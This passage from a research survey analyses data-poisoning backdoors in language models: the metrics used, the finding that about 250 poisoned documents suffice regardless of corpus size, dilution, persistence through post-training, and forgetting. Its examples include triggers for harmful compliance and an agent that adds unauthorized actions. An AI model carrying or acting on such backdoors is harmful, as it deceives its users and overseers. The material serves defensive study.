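perplexity = 2^(log-perplexity / number of tokens)

If a three-token text has a total negative log-probability of 6 bits, it averages 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 2² = 4, as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer with a separate language model and counted it as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which corresponds to a typical token probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average. Subtracting the perplexity without the trigger corrects for how predictable a model's ordinary writing is. Counting answers above a threshold, as Zhang and colleagues did, prevents a few extremely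 garbled answers from dominating the result.

A preference between two products does have specific answers to compare, but with only two candidates the maximum exposure is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the attacker chose the product at random, a clean model would reach that maximum half the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, one favouring the target and the other its rival. They used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, with test questions that weren't in the poison, and reported how many more pairs favoured the target in the poisoned model than in a clean one. With 50 pairs and randomly chosen targets, the target would usually win between 18 and 32 pairs by chance, so 35 wins would suggest poison, although the result for any single pair would not.

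The size of the preference is more informative than the winner:

log₂ [Pr(answer favouring target) / Pr(answer favouring rival)]

Suppose the rival's answer is twice as probable as the target's in the clean model, and the target's is four times as probable as the rival's in the poisoned one. The value rises from −1 to 2, a shift of 3 bits. For another pair it might rise from 1 to 4, which is an equally large shift, but a count of wins would not change because the target was already ahead.

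A third difficulty arises with backdoors that make an assistant comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A base model has not learned to refuse and continues harmful text much as it continues any other text, so the trigger has no refusal to remove. Souly and colleagues explain that testers can evaluate such a backdoor only after the training that teaches the model to refuse. To follow a backdoor during pretraining, they planted one that switches the output from English to German. An unprompted switch is abnormal at every stage of training, and recognizing it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

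### Measuring the behaviour itself

Behavioural measures depend on what the model writes, or on how it compares a few specific answers. Each suits a different kind of poison.

| Measure | Definition | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears | Recognizable behaviours, such as a language switch, a fixed action or compliance after safety training |
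| Clean accuracy | Share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally | Checking that a backdoor stays hidden |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Share of prompts with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally | Checking how specific the trigger is |
| Rise in perplexity | Perplexity of the output with the trigger minus perplexity without it | Random gibberish |
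| Relative likelihood | Probability of one answer compared with that of another | Preferences and false claims |
| Success in at least one of k samples | Share of prompts on which the behaviour appears at least once in k attempts | Rare behaviours, or attackers who can try repeatedly |

ASR means little without clean accuracy. A model that switches to German on 90% of triggered prompts has a backdoor if it otherwise stays in English, but not if it also switches on 90% of ordinary prompts, because then the trigger makes no difference.

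Near-trigger accuracy can show that a backdoor is still imprecise. In tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues found that a short burst of poisoned data left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, meaning that some lookalike triggers also activated the backdoor. Near-trigger accuracy then recovered quickly as the model trained on clean text.

The tester has to decide in advance which lookalikes count as triggers. A response to a similar string is an error if the backdoor is meant to respond to one exact string, but a success if the string is an unseen member of a trigger family like the one Hu and colleagues used.

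Detecting the behaviour can also introduce errors. Hu and colleagues automatically searched the agents' output for the planted command, then had another language model check a sample of the matches. It classified 98.5% of the sampled commands as working as written for one type of trigger, and 93.7% for the other. This is good evidence that few matches were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many working variants the search missed.

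### How success grows with the number of samples

If a planted behaviour appears with probability p on a given prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula used for repeated extraction attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula for verbatim extraction by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 texts, and the results matched it.

| Chance per sample | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 32 | k = 100 |
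|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 27.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 80.6% | 99.4% |

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using it on an average over many prompts can give badly wrong results. With their less effective trigger, Hu and colleagues' finished 4-billion-parameter agents showed the planted behaviour in 1.8% of samples on average. If every prompt had that same chance, 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 samples, but only 10.5% did. The successes clustered on a minority of prompts, where about one sample in six succeeded, while most prompts produced none. Variation between training runs doesn't explain the gap, because the formula gives 73% for the run with the highest rate per sample, 4.0%, and no run exceeded 20%.

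Sampling exactly k times per prompt gives only a yes or a no for each prompt. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, describe a steadier estimate. Draw a larger number of samples, n, count the successes, c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 200 samples, the estimate for k = 10 is 9.8%. For scores between 0 and 1, the same approach estimates the expected highest score among k samples. Zhang and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt. They scored each answer by how much of the prompt it reproduced and used the highest of 10 scores.

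Reisizadeh and colleagues developed their measure to test unlearning, further training intended to remove particular knowledge. Many models that seemed to have forgotten a text under greedy decoding produced its content when sampled repeatedly. But taking the best of many attempts can also make a model appear to remember text it was never trained on. In one of their examples, a question about the new number of a bus route, a comparison model retrained without the relevant text also gave the right answer at least once in 64 samples.

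More samples give a clean model more chances to show the behaviour by accident. Suppose a poisoned model recommends a certain product in 3% of answers and a clean model does so in 1%. With one sample per prompt, the difference is 2 percentage points. With 50 samples, the chance of at least one recommendation is 78% for the poisoned model and 39% for the clean one, so the difference is much easier to see. With 500, both are above 99% and the difference almost disappears. The tester should therefore fix k, the number of samples per prompt, in advance and use the same value for both models.

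### Persistence and the clean twin

Persistence compares a poisoned model with its clean twin, an otherwise identical model trained without the poison. For any measure m and post-training stage s, its size is

average m of poisoned models after s − average m of clean models after s

The averages are over repeated training runs, which differ in their random starting parameters and often in the order of their data. "Measurable" means the difference is too large for this variation to explain.

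Research on memorization also compares models trained with and without a text, as in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) extends this comparison to estimate how training on a text at one step affects the model at a later step. When measuring persistence, the earlier step is in pretraining and the later one is after instruction tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning.

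The clean twin must go through the same post-training as the poisoned model. Suppose a poisoned model recommends a product in 70% of answers after instruction tuning and 60% after DPO, while the clean twin's rate falls from 50% to 40%. The difference is 20 points at both stages, so DPO only made both models less likely to recommend the product. Without the clean twin's rates, the poisoned model's drop could be mistaken for DPO removing part of the planted preference.

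A single pair of models may not be enough to measure a text's effect. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in language models, notes that comparing one model trained with the text and one trained without it gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. The noise can be very large. Hu and colleagues trained three poisoned models with 1.7 billion parameters for each trigger, and with the more effective trigger the final success rates, counting any success in 32 samples, ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. They trained only one clean model of each size, which was reasonable because no clean model ever produced the planted command. But clean models also vary in how often they favour a product, so a tester would need several of them to measure a planted product preference.

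Wei and colleagues added a control within each model, which takes less compute than training a clean twin. They randomly assigned each text a number of copies, including zero, and removed matching documents from the original corpus to keep the counts accurate. The texts with zero copies were the control group. A tester could do the same with harmless backdoors by planting some triggers and holding others back. The tester would still need the clean twin for poison that changes the model's behaviour everywhere, because the model's responses to prompts with held-back triggers would change too.

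The result also depends on which behaviour the tester measures. After post-training, Zhang and colleagues' compliance backdoor did not consistently increase the share of unsafe answers, so by that measure it did not persist. But the trigger still had a drastic, unintended effect on the output, often making it incoherent.

Measuring only the base model can overstate or understate how often the finished assistant shows the planted behaviour. In the invented example above, the base model readily produces the planted phrase but the finished assistant almost never does. Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their 4-billion-parameter models. With the more effective trigger, the average success rate in 32 samples rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after instruction tuning. The instruction data was clean, so it could not have taught the planted command. The researchers attribute the rise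 to the chat format used in the test, which the base models had not yet learned.

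## Number of copies, share of the corpus and model size

Planted text makes up a very small share of any large corpus, and that share shrinks as developers collect more clean text. An attacker needs more planted pages for a larger corpus if clean text dilutes them, but a fixed number is enough if dilution is weak. Two studies from October 2025 seem to disagree about how much dilution matters. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every corpus size they tried. Wei and colleagues found that a model memorized text less well when its corpus was five times larger, even though the number of copies was the same.

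### 250 documents at every size

Earlier pretraining experiments, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, set the amount of poison as a percentage of the corpus and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and let the corpus grow with the model. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called compute-optimal because it gives roughly the best model for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the compute-optimal amount of text.

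This made eight combinations of model and corpus. The team trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models. The table gives the poison rate for 250 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Amount of data | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | half | 0.0070% |
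| 600 million | 12 billion | compute-optimal | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | double | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | half | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | compute-optimal | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | double | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | compute-optimal | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | compute-optimal | 0.00016% |

With 250 or 500 documents, the gibberish backdoor had raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in every combination, far above the team's threshold of 50. The attack failed with 100 documents. The poison rate falls by a factor of 43 from the top of the table to the bottom, but the attack does not visibly weaken.

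The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, a model 40% of the way through training had seen about 100 of its 250, whatever its size. The curves for different models matched most closely in the runs with 500 documents, where the ranges across seeds all overlapped.

To vary the mixture more widely, Souly and colleagues used a method that needed less compute. They resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model with saved intermediate versions, from its halfway point with poisoned data for their English-to-German backdoor. In runs of 300 batches, each with 1,024 sequences, they varied the poisoned share of the sequences from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 300 poisoned sequences to about 15,000. Runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar success rates, even though those with a lower share had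 also trained on far more clean text.

When poison was packed more densely into batches, the model needed more poisoned sequences to reach the same attack success rate. Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poison and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing of the batches hardly mattered. To see how density changes training, consider 512 poisoned sequences, which can fill half of one batch or a tenth of five batches. The model is updated on poison once in the first case and five times in the second. The researchers suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they leave this for further study. They expect the effect to be unimportant in realistic attacks, because a few hundred documents scattered over a web corpus would rarely share a batch.

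### The same copies in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues varied the size of the corpus at each model size. Their eight main models cover every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of filtered web text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions (with and without inserted texts). The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one.

The team randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer texts at the higher counts. Smaller collections of texts used only 0, 1, 16 and 256. The copies came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. To check whether learning one text affected the learning of another, the team trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one category of text (copyright-related passages, personal information or test questions). Each matched the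 full model on its own category, so the texts seem to have interfered with each other very little.

In nearly all the tests of the 8-billion-parameter models, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. In the smaller corpus, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the sets of test questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the size of the corpus determines how well a model memorizes it, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data.

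The experiment shows that the count alone doesn't determine memorization of these texts. It is weaker evidence that only the share matters. If only the share mattered, 80 copies in 500 billion tokens would have the same effect as 16 copies in 100 billion. But memorization at equal counts would also be weaker in the larger corpus if just 25 copies there were enough to match the effect of 16 in the smaller one.

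The counts in the two studies also measure different things, because Wei and colleagues inserted exact duplicates, while each poisoned document in the other study combined the same trigger with different text. To test how much exact repetition matters, Wei and colleagues trained more models on biographies reworded by another language model, replacing each copy with a different version. Given the rest of a biography and a list of options, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the correct missing fact 89% of the time after training on reworded versions and 100% of the time after training on exact copies. But when the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on reworded versions did better at high counts. Varied documents can therefore teach an association that the model recalls more easily from a new prompt, even if it knows the original wording less well.

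### When the model and the corpus grow together

In a compute-optimal series, larger models also have larger corpora, so the series can't separate the effects of model size and corpus size. Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same corpus for 500 billion tokens. Each figure in the table below is the share of random pairs in which the model assigned a higher average probability per token to an inserted text than to a held-back text of the same kind. Chance is 50%.

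| Text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from unpopular books | 1 billion | 52% | 50% | 55% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Passages from unpopular books | 8 billion | 54% | 56% | 73% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Biographies | 1 billion | 51% | 56% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| Biographies | 8 billion | 54% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Test questions | 1 billion | 50% | 52% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
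| Test questions | 8 billion | 53% | 63% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The larger model scored well above the smaller one at 16 copies. For the book passages, 16 copies in the larger model had the same effect as 64 in the smaller one, and the ratio was roughly similar for the other texts. The larger model, with about seven times as many parameters, therefore needed around a quarter as many copies, though this is a rough estimate from a single pair of models. The figures for one copy are close to noise, since an 8-billion-parameter model that had never trained on the inserted texts scored between 49% and 52% on the same comparisons.

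Among models of about 1 billion parameters with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the deeper ones memorized slightly more, so depth matters as well as parameter count. Hu and colleagues also kept the corpus fixed and found that their backdoor was stronger in larger models after post-training. Neither result shows what happens when the corpus grows with the model.

If larger models need fewer copies and larger corpora require more, the two effects work against each other in a compute-optimal series. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that

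copies needed = k · Dᵃ / Pᵇ

where D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of parameters, and k, a and b are constants. With D = 20P, the number of copies needed is proportional to P^(a−b). It stays constant if neither the corpus nor the model size matters (a = b = 0), but it also stays constant if both matter a great deal and cancel out (a = b = 0.7, for example). Souly and colleagues themselves note that larger size may make a model easier to poison, provided that clean data has at least a small dampening effect.

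Their runs with half and double the usual data help separate these cases. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents were too few at 6 billion tokens, while 250 were enough at 24 billion. The number needed therefore rose by a factor of less than 2.5 while the corpus grew fourfold. If the number had to grow in proportion to the corpus, more than 400 documents would have been needed at 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter runs gave the same result.

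The number of poisoned documents needed could still grow more slowly than the corpus. If it grew with the square root of corpus size, it could be 120 at 6 billion tokens and 240 at 24 billion, which fits the outcomes. The same rule would require 2.2 times as many copies in the larger of Wei and colleagues' two corpora as in the smaller, enough to produce noticeable dilution, so the final outcomes of the two studies are compatible. The learning curves are harder to reconcile with a square-root rule, because doubling the number of documents needed should have visibly delayed the backdoor. For this backdoor, the number needed probably depends less on corpus size than that rule implies, although each curve averages only three runs.

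Whether dilution and model size cancel out matters for current models because developers often train small models on far more than the compute-optimal amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the compute-optimal amount, while Souly and colleagues used at most twice that amount. The models that Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens are a closer match, at about 22 times the compute-optimal amount for the smaller size and 3.7 times for the larger, but they provide evidence only about memorized text, not backdoors.

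### A hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning experiments avoid the cancellation problem because the model stays the same while the data set grows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model that Meta released in 2024, on data that included poisoned examples meant to create a backdoor for complying with harmful requests. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and took the median of five runs per setting. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as the amount of clean data increased.

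The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, although the harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples. The reason is unclear because OpenAI did not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. For a backdoor that switched the language to German, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In a set of 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% ASR from 90 to 20.

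The team then looked for equations to describe these results, using symbolic regression, in which a program searches through possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. For the Llama experiments it found

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The exponent is minus 0.86 to the power of β, so it shrinks toward zero as β grows. With 20 poisoned examples:

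0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049

n = 1,000: ASR ≈ 0.86 · 1,000^(−0.049) ≈ 0.86 · 0.713 ≈ 0.61

n = 100,000: ASR ≈ 0.86 · 100,000^(−0.049) ≈ 0.86 · 0.569 ≈ 0.49

When the poisoned share falls from 2% to 0.02%, ASR falls only from 61% to 49%. Under this equation, restoring ASR to 61% would take between three and four more poisoned examples, compared with 1,980 more if the share determined ASR. The number needed for a given ASR grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

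The effect of clean data also varies along the curve. The values below come from the equation, not from separate experiments.

| Poisoned examples | ASR with n = 1,000 | ASR with n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

The larger data set cuts ASR by nearly two-thirds at 10 poisoned examples, but at 50, ASR is so close to its maximum that dilution would be almost impossible to detect. Saturation can also hide the effect of model size. At 256 copies, both models distinguish inserted texts from held-back ones almost perfectly, so a tester who looked only at those results would conclude that size makes no difference. Saturation may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, since Wei and colleagues measured memorization at counts low enough for differences to show. It can't explain all of it, because the pretraining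 backdoor also developed at a similar pace in different corpora before it reached full strength.

### Checking the fitted equations

The equation for the language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo is

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here too, β counts individual poisoned examples. As printed, the equation reaches 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and about 37 for n = 100,000, but reaching 80% in the experiments took 50 to 90. Rounding could explain the gap. If the constant printed as 0.9 were 0.94 before rounding, the equation would give about 54 and 63.

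For the Pythia pretraining experiments, the equation has no n at all:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

In this equation, β almost certainly counts whole batches, so β = 4 means 4,096 poisoned sequences, although Souly and colleagues define β as the number of poisoned samples in all three equations. The equation gives an ASR of 90% at β = 4, and their other pretraining results all suggest that this would take far more than four poisoned sequences. Four batches would match an experiment in which they trained three intermediate versions of Pythia 6.9B on batches made up entirely of poison. All three versions reached a high ASR after four batches, however much clean text they had already seen.

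The paper describes its results as trends instead of scaling laws because many different formulas would fit equally well within the range tested. Adding or removing some data, or allowing the program to use other mathematical operations, could produce a different equation. The rules for choosing a formula also favoured ones that contained n, the size of the data set, so its presence in the two fine-tuning equations is not in itself evidence that size matters. The Llama equation can never exceed 86%, although one model with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The equations are useful for describing how weak the dependence on clean data was in these experiments, but they are a poor basis for predicting results in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

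### Longer gaps and competing text

The two pretraining studies also spaced their planted texts differently. In the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, 250 poisoned documents were about 1 billion tokens apart on average. When Wei and colleagues planted 16 copies of a text, the average gap was about 6 billion tokens in their smaller corpus and 31 billion in their larger one. A model trains on unrelated text during these gaps and may forget part of what it learned, as Wei and colleagues found when they inserted texts only early in training. With 256 copies in the larger corpus of 500 billion tokens, the average gap was about 2 billion tokens. That is close to the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues in both count and spacing, and both studies found strong learning under these conditions.

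Another difference is how much clean text competes with the poisoned text. Clean data that never contains the trigger can't directly contradict a backdoor, but it can contradict a fact in a biography. The web contains many sentences about where people were born or went to university, and each one trains the model to complete similar sentences differently. A larger corpus contains more of these sentences, so on this explanation dilution should affect facts and have little effect on backdoors.

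The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wei and colleagues found dilution on nearly all their tests, including the probability of book passages. The exact wording of those passages hardly occurs elsewhere, so competition from similar facts can't fully explain their dilution. The passages also differ from a backdoor because they contain much more information than a rule such as "write gibberish after this string".

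The Llama fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues show that a great deal of unrelated data barely weakens the backdoor, but they leave open what a great deal of closely related data would do. For every poisoned example, the data sets included exactly one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals were the clean examples most similar to the poison, and their ratio to it stayed fixed while the number of ordinary, harmless instructions grew.

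The published pretraining results can't separate the effects of competition and spacing, because the two teams planted different kinds of text in different corpora. A direct test would plant a backdoor and a set of ordinary facts in the same two corpora, with equal numbers of documents and equal gaps, and measure both well below saturation. If dilution weakened only the facts, competition would be the better explanation, but if it also weakened the backdoor, forgetting during the longer gaps would be more likely.

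### Tests and theories from 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) directly varied the amount of closely related clean data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, as an agent with a backdoor that, when triggered, added an unauthorized action to the one the user had requested. The clean examples were versions of the same conversations without the trigger or the extra action. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as learned if ASR was at least 90%.

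No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and even 750 were not enough when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common in runs with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. This supports the claim that the count matters more than the share, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The "near-constant" number is constant only within one setup. The agent backdoor, which involved a different model, behaviour and training method, needed roughly ten times as many examples as the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

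Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run near the threshold therefore does not reliably show whether a dose is sufficient.

The share did affect how specific the backdoor was. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were in the majority. Closely related clean examples apparently taught the model when not to show the behaviour, without noticeably raising the number of poisoned examples it needed to learn the backdoor. This fits the idea that a distinctive trigger protects a backdoor from competition, at least in fine-tuning.

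Diluting poisoned data with clean examples is not always a defence, because the clean examples can help a model learn the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model wrote lists of numbers for one named user while instructed to answer in German, and further lists for other users without that instruction. A "student" model fine-tuned on a few thousand of the named user's lists alone continued to answer in English. When the training data also contained the other users' lists, the student answered in German whenever the prompt contained the named user's name, and in English for other names. The contrast between the two groups of lists may have led the model to associate the name with German.

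In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik try to explain theoretically why so little poison is enough. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. An attacker controls a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only combine features that are fixed in advance, the attack's success depends on πα². If it can also learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger, and success depends on πα⁴. To offset a 100-fold drop in the poisoned fraction, α must be 10 times larger in the first case but only about 3.2 times larger in the second.

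The same difference appeared when they trained small networks on images. It may explain why dilution has only a weak effect in language models, which also learn their own features. But in this theory, a trigger of fixed strength still becomes less effective as the poisoned share π falls. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it can't represent a fixed number of poisoned examples. It is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues but doesn't predict them.

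For some kinds of damage, the share is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary, clean text. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and training length, and found that the relative rise in perplexity approximately followed

rise = C · εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate. In a simple theory, a would be 2, because a model near its best possible settings loses very little from a small push away from them. Doubling the poison rate would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both C and a changed with model size and the length of training. These experiments used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and they didn't vary the number of poisoned documents separately from the share. Their measure is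 an average over all clean text, so it could easily miss a backdoor.

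## Position in training and forgetting

Two planted texts with the same number of copies can affect the finished model very differently if one appears early in pretraining and the other near the end. A text becomes more probable when the model trains on it, then less probable as the model trains on other text. How much of the increase remains at the end of pretraining depends on how large it was, how fast it decays and how soon another copy appears.

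### The jump and the decay

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process step by step. They resumed pretraining from saved versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or reworded each time. They then continued training on ordinary text.

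The model assigned a higher probability to the facts in a passage almost immediately after training on it. This probability peaked a few steps later, because the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) spreads the effect of each batch over several updates. It then fell until the next copy of the passage appeared. The probability rose overall because each copy increased it by slightly more than it had fallen since the previous copy.

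To measure the decay, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain was left t steps after the final peak:

share retained = [L(peak + t) − L(before)] / [L(peak) − L(before)]

Here L is the log probability of the fact, and "before" means before the first copy. Suppose L rises from −20 bits to −12 and falls back to −18 over the next 1,000 steps. The model has retained 2 of the 8 bits it gained, or 25%. If the share retained reaches zero before the model sees another copy, none of the earlier gain is left for the new copy to add to.

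The decay followed a power law, fast at first and then slower. Exact copies produced larger initial gains than reworded passages, but those gains faded faster, and by 2,000 steps the two were similar. Poisoned documents that repeat a trigger in varied text are more like the reworded passages than the exact copies. Forgetting was slower with batches of 2,048 sequences than with batches of 128.

Chang and colleagues found that the model learned new facts about equally well, on average, after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, even when they held the learning rate constant. This suggests that late text has an advantage mainly because the model has less time to forget it.

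### Earlier measurements of forgetting

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) studied whether forgetting protects the privacy of people whose data appears early in training. They counted an example as forgotten after k steps if a chosen privacy attack succeeded no more often than a chosen rate, such as 50% for a guess between two options. A stronger attack might still detect an example that meets this definition.

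In one experiment, a speech recognition model trained on data with canaries repeated 20 times, and the canaries were removed after 50,000 steps. Their average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, making them more than 300 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above chance. In a language model with 110 million parameters, the exposure of canaries made of random tokens reached only about 2 and returned to chance within 10,000 steps.

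Jagielski and colleagues found that canaries with more copies started at a higher exposure and took longer to fall to any given level. This doesn't conflict with the finding that exact copies fade faster than reworded ones, which comes from Chang and colleagues, who used equal numbers of copies of each.

A further experiment showed how much the result depends on what the tester knows. Someone with the full data set of a small image classifier, and the exact order of its batches, could repeat the training with and without an example and tell with 97% accuracy whether the example had been used, even after many further passes over the data. The example still affected the parameters, but an outsider could not separate its effect from the random variation in training.

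Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied test questions that leak into pretraining data. The compute-optimal amount of text for their 124-million-parameter model is about 2.5 billion tokens, and they trained it on 15 times that amount. They inserted the questions only during the second 2.5 billion tokens, up to 144 times each. After another 2.5 billion clean tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions than on held-back ones, however many times they had been inserted. After 12.5 billion clean tokens, the difference had disappeared even for questions inserted 144 times.

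The clean text had to be new for the effect to disappear. When the team repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting levelled off before that point. This may explain why some earlier studies, which trained models on a small data set many times, found that models never forget certain examples.

The same team inserted test questions four times each into the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone 25,000 steps (roughly 100 billion tokens) later. When the researchers stretched the forgetting curve of a 1-billion-parameter version by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, it matched the larger model's curve. This suggests that larger models forget more slowly in proportion to their size, although the comparison covers only two models.

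Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings and other unique information might behave differently from test questions. A backdoor with a rare trigger is arguably closer to a unique string than to a test question, so these results can't reliably show how long a model takes to forget poison.

### Learning rate and weight decay

A high learning rate makes each update larger, so the model learns more from a planted text, but if the rate stays high, updates on later text also disturb more of what it learned. A text therefore has the best chance of lasting if it appears just before the learning rate falls. Jagielski and colleagues saw this in an image model whose learning rate dropped tenfold partway through training. The model forgot examples inserted shortly before the drop much more slowly than examples inserted after it.

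Weight decay also contributes to forgetting. At every step, this common training technique shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero, including whatever earlier updates added to them. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay setting, the share of an update from step s that remains at step T is

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) · (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − γ_Tλ) ≈ exp(−λ · sum of the learning rates after step s)

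With a constant learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step. About 37% of an update remains after 100,000 steps, and about 1% after 460,000.

Bordt and colleagues found that their model forgot the inserted questions faster than this formula predicts at all four weight decay settings they tried. Forgetting also occurred without any weight decay. They therefore used the formula as a rough upper limit on what a model retains in large training runs. They estimated that OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training. Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, had probably forgotten the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1.

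The formula covers only an update's direct contribution to the parameters. An early update also changes the starting point for every later one, and this effect can outlast the direct contribution. Jagielski and colleagues constructed an extreme case with a clustering method, in which a single unusual point determined the final clusters and adding more data never changed them back. They did not see this permanence in ordinary neural networks, but the example shows that forgetting is not guaranteed for every kind of model.

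### Texts inserted in one part of training

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of position directly with six 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Two models received all the inserted texts in either the first or the second half of training, and the other four each received them in a single quarter. The numbers of copies matched those in the main experiments, so the results can be compared with those from a model whose copies were spread over the whole run.

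Texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization in the final model. Texts inserted only in the last quarter left more memorization than texts spread evenly through training, and the model could reproduce more of them. In saved versions of the models, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked at the last one and then declined. Wei and colleagues note that an extraction study by More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025) also found text from the end of training easier to recover.

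Poisoned texts seen in the last quarter of training had a larger lasting effect than early ones, even though they produced smaller updates. The learning rate fell along a smooth curve from 0.0004 to 0.00004, so during the last quarter it was between about a quarter and a tenth of its peak. The late texts had little training after them, which evidently outweighed the lower learning rate.

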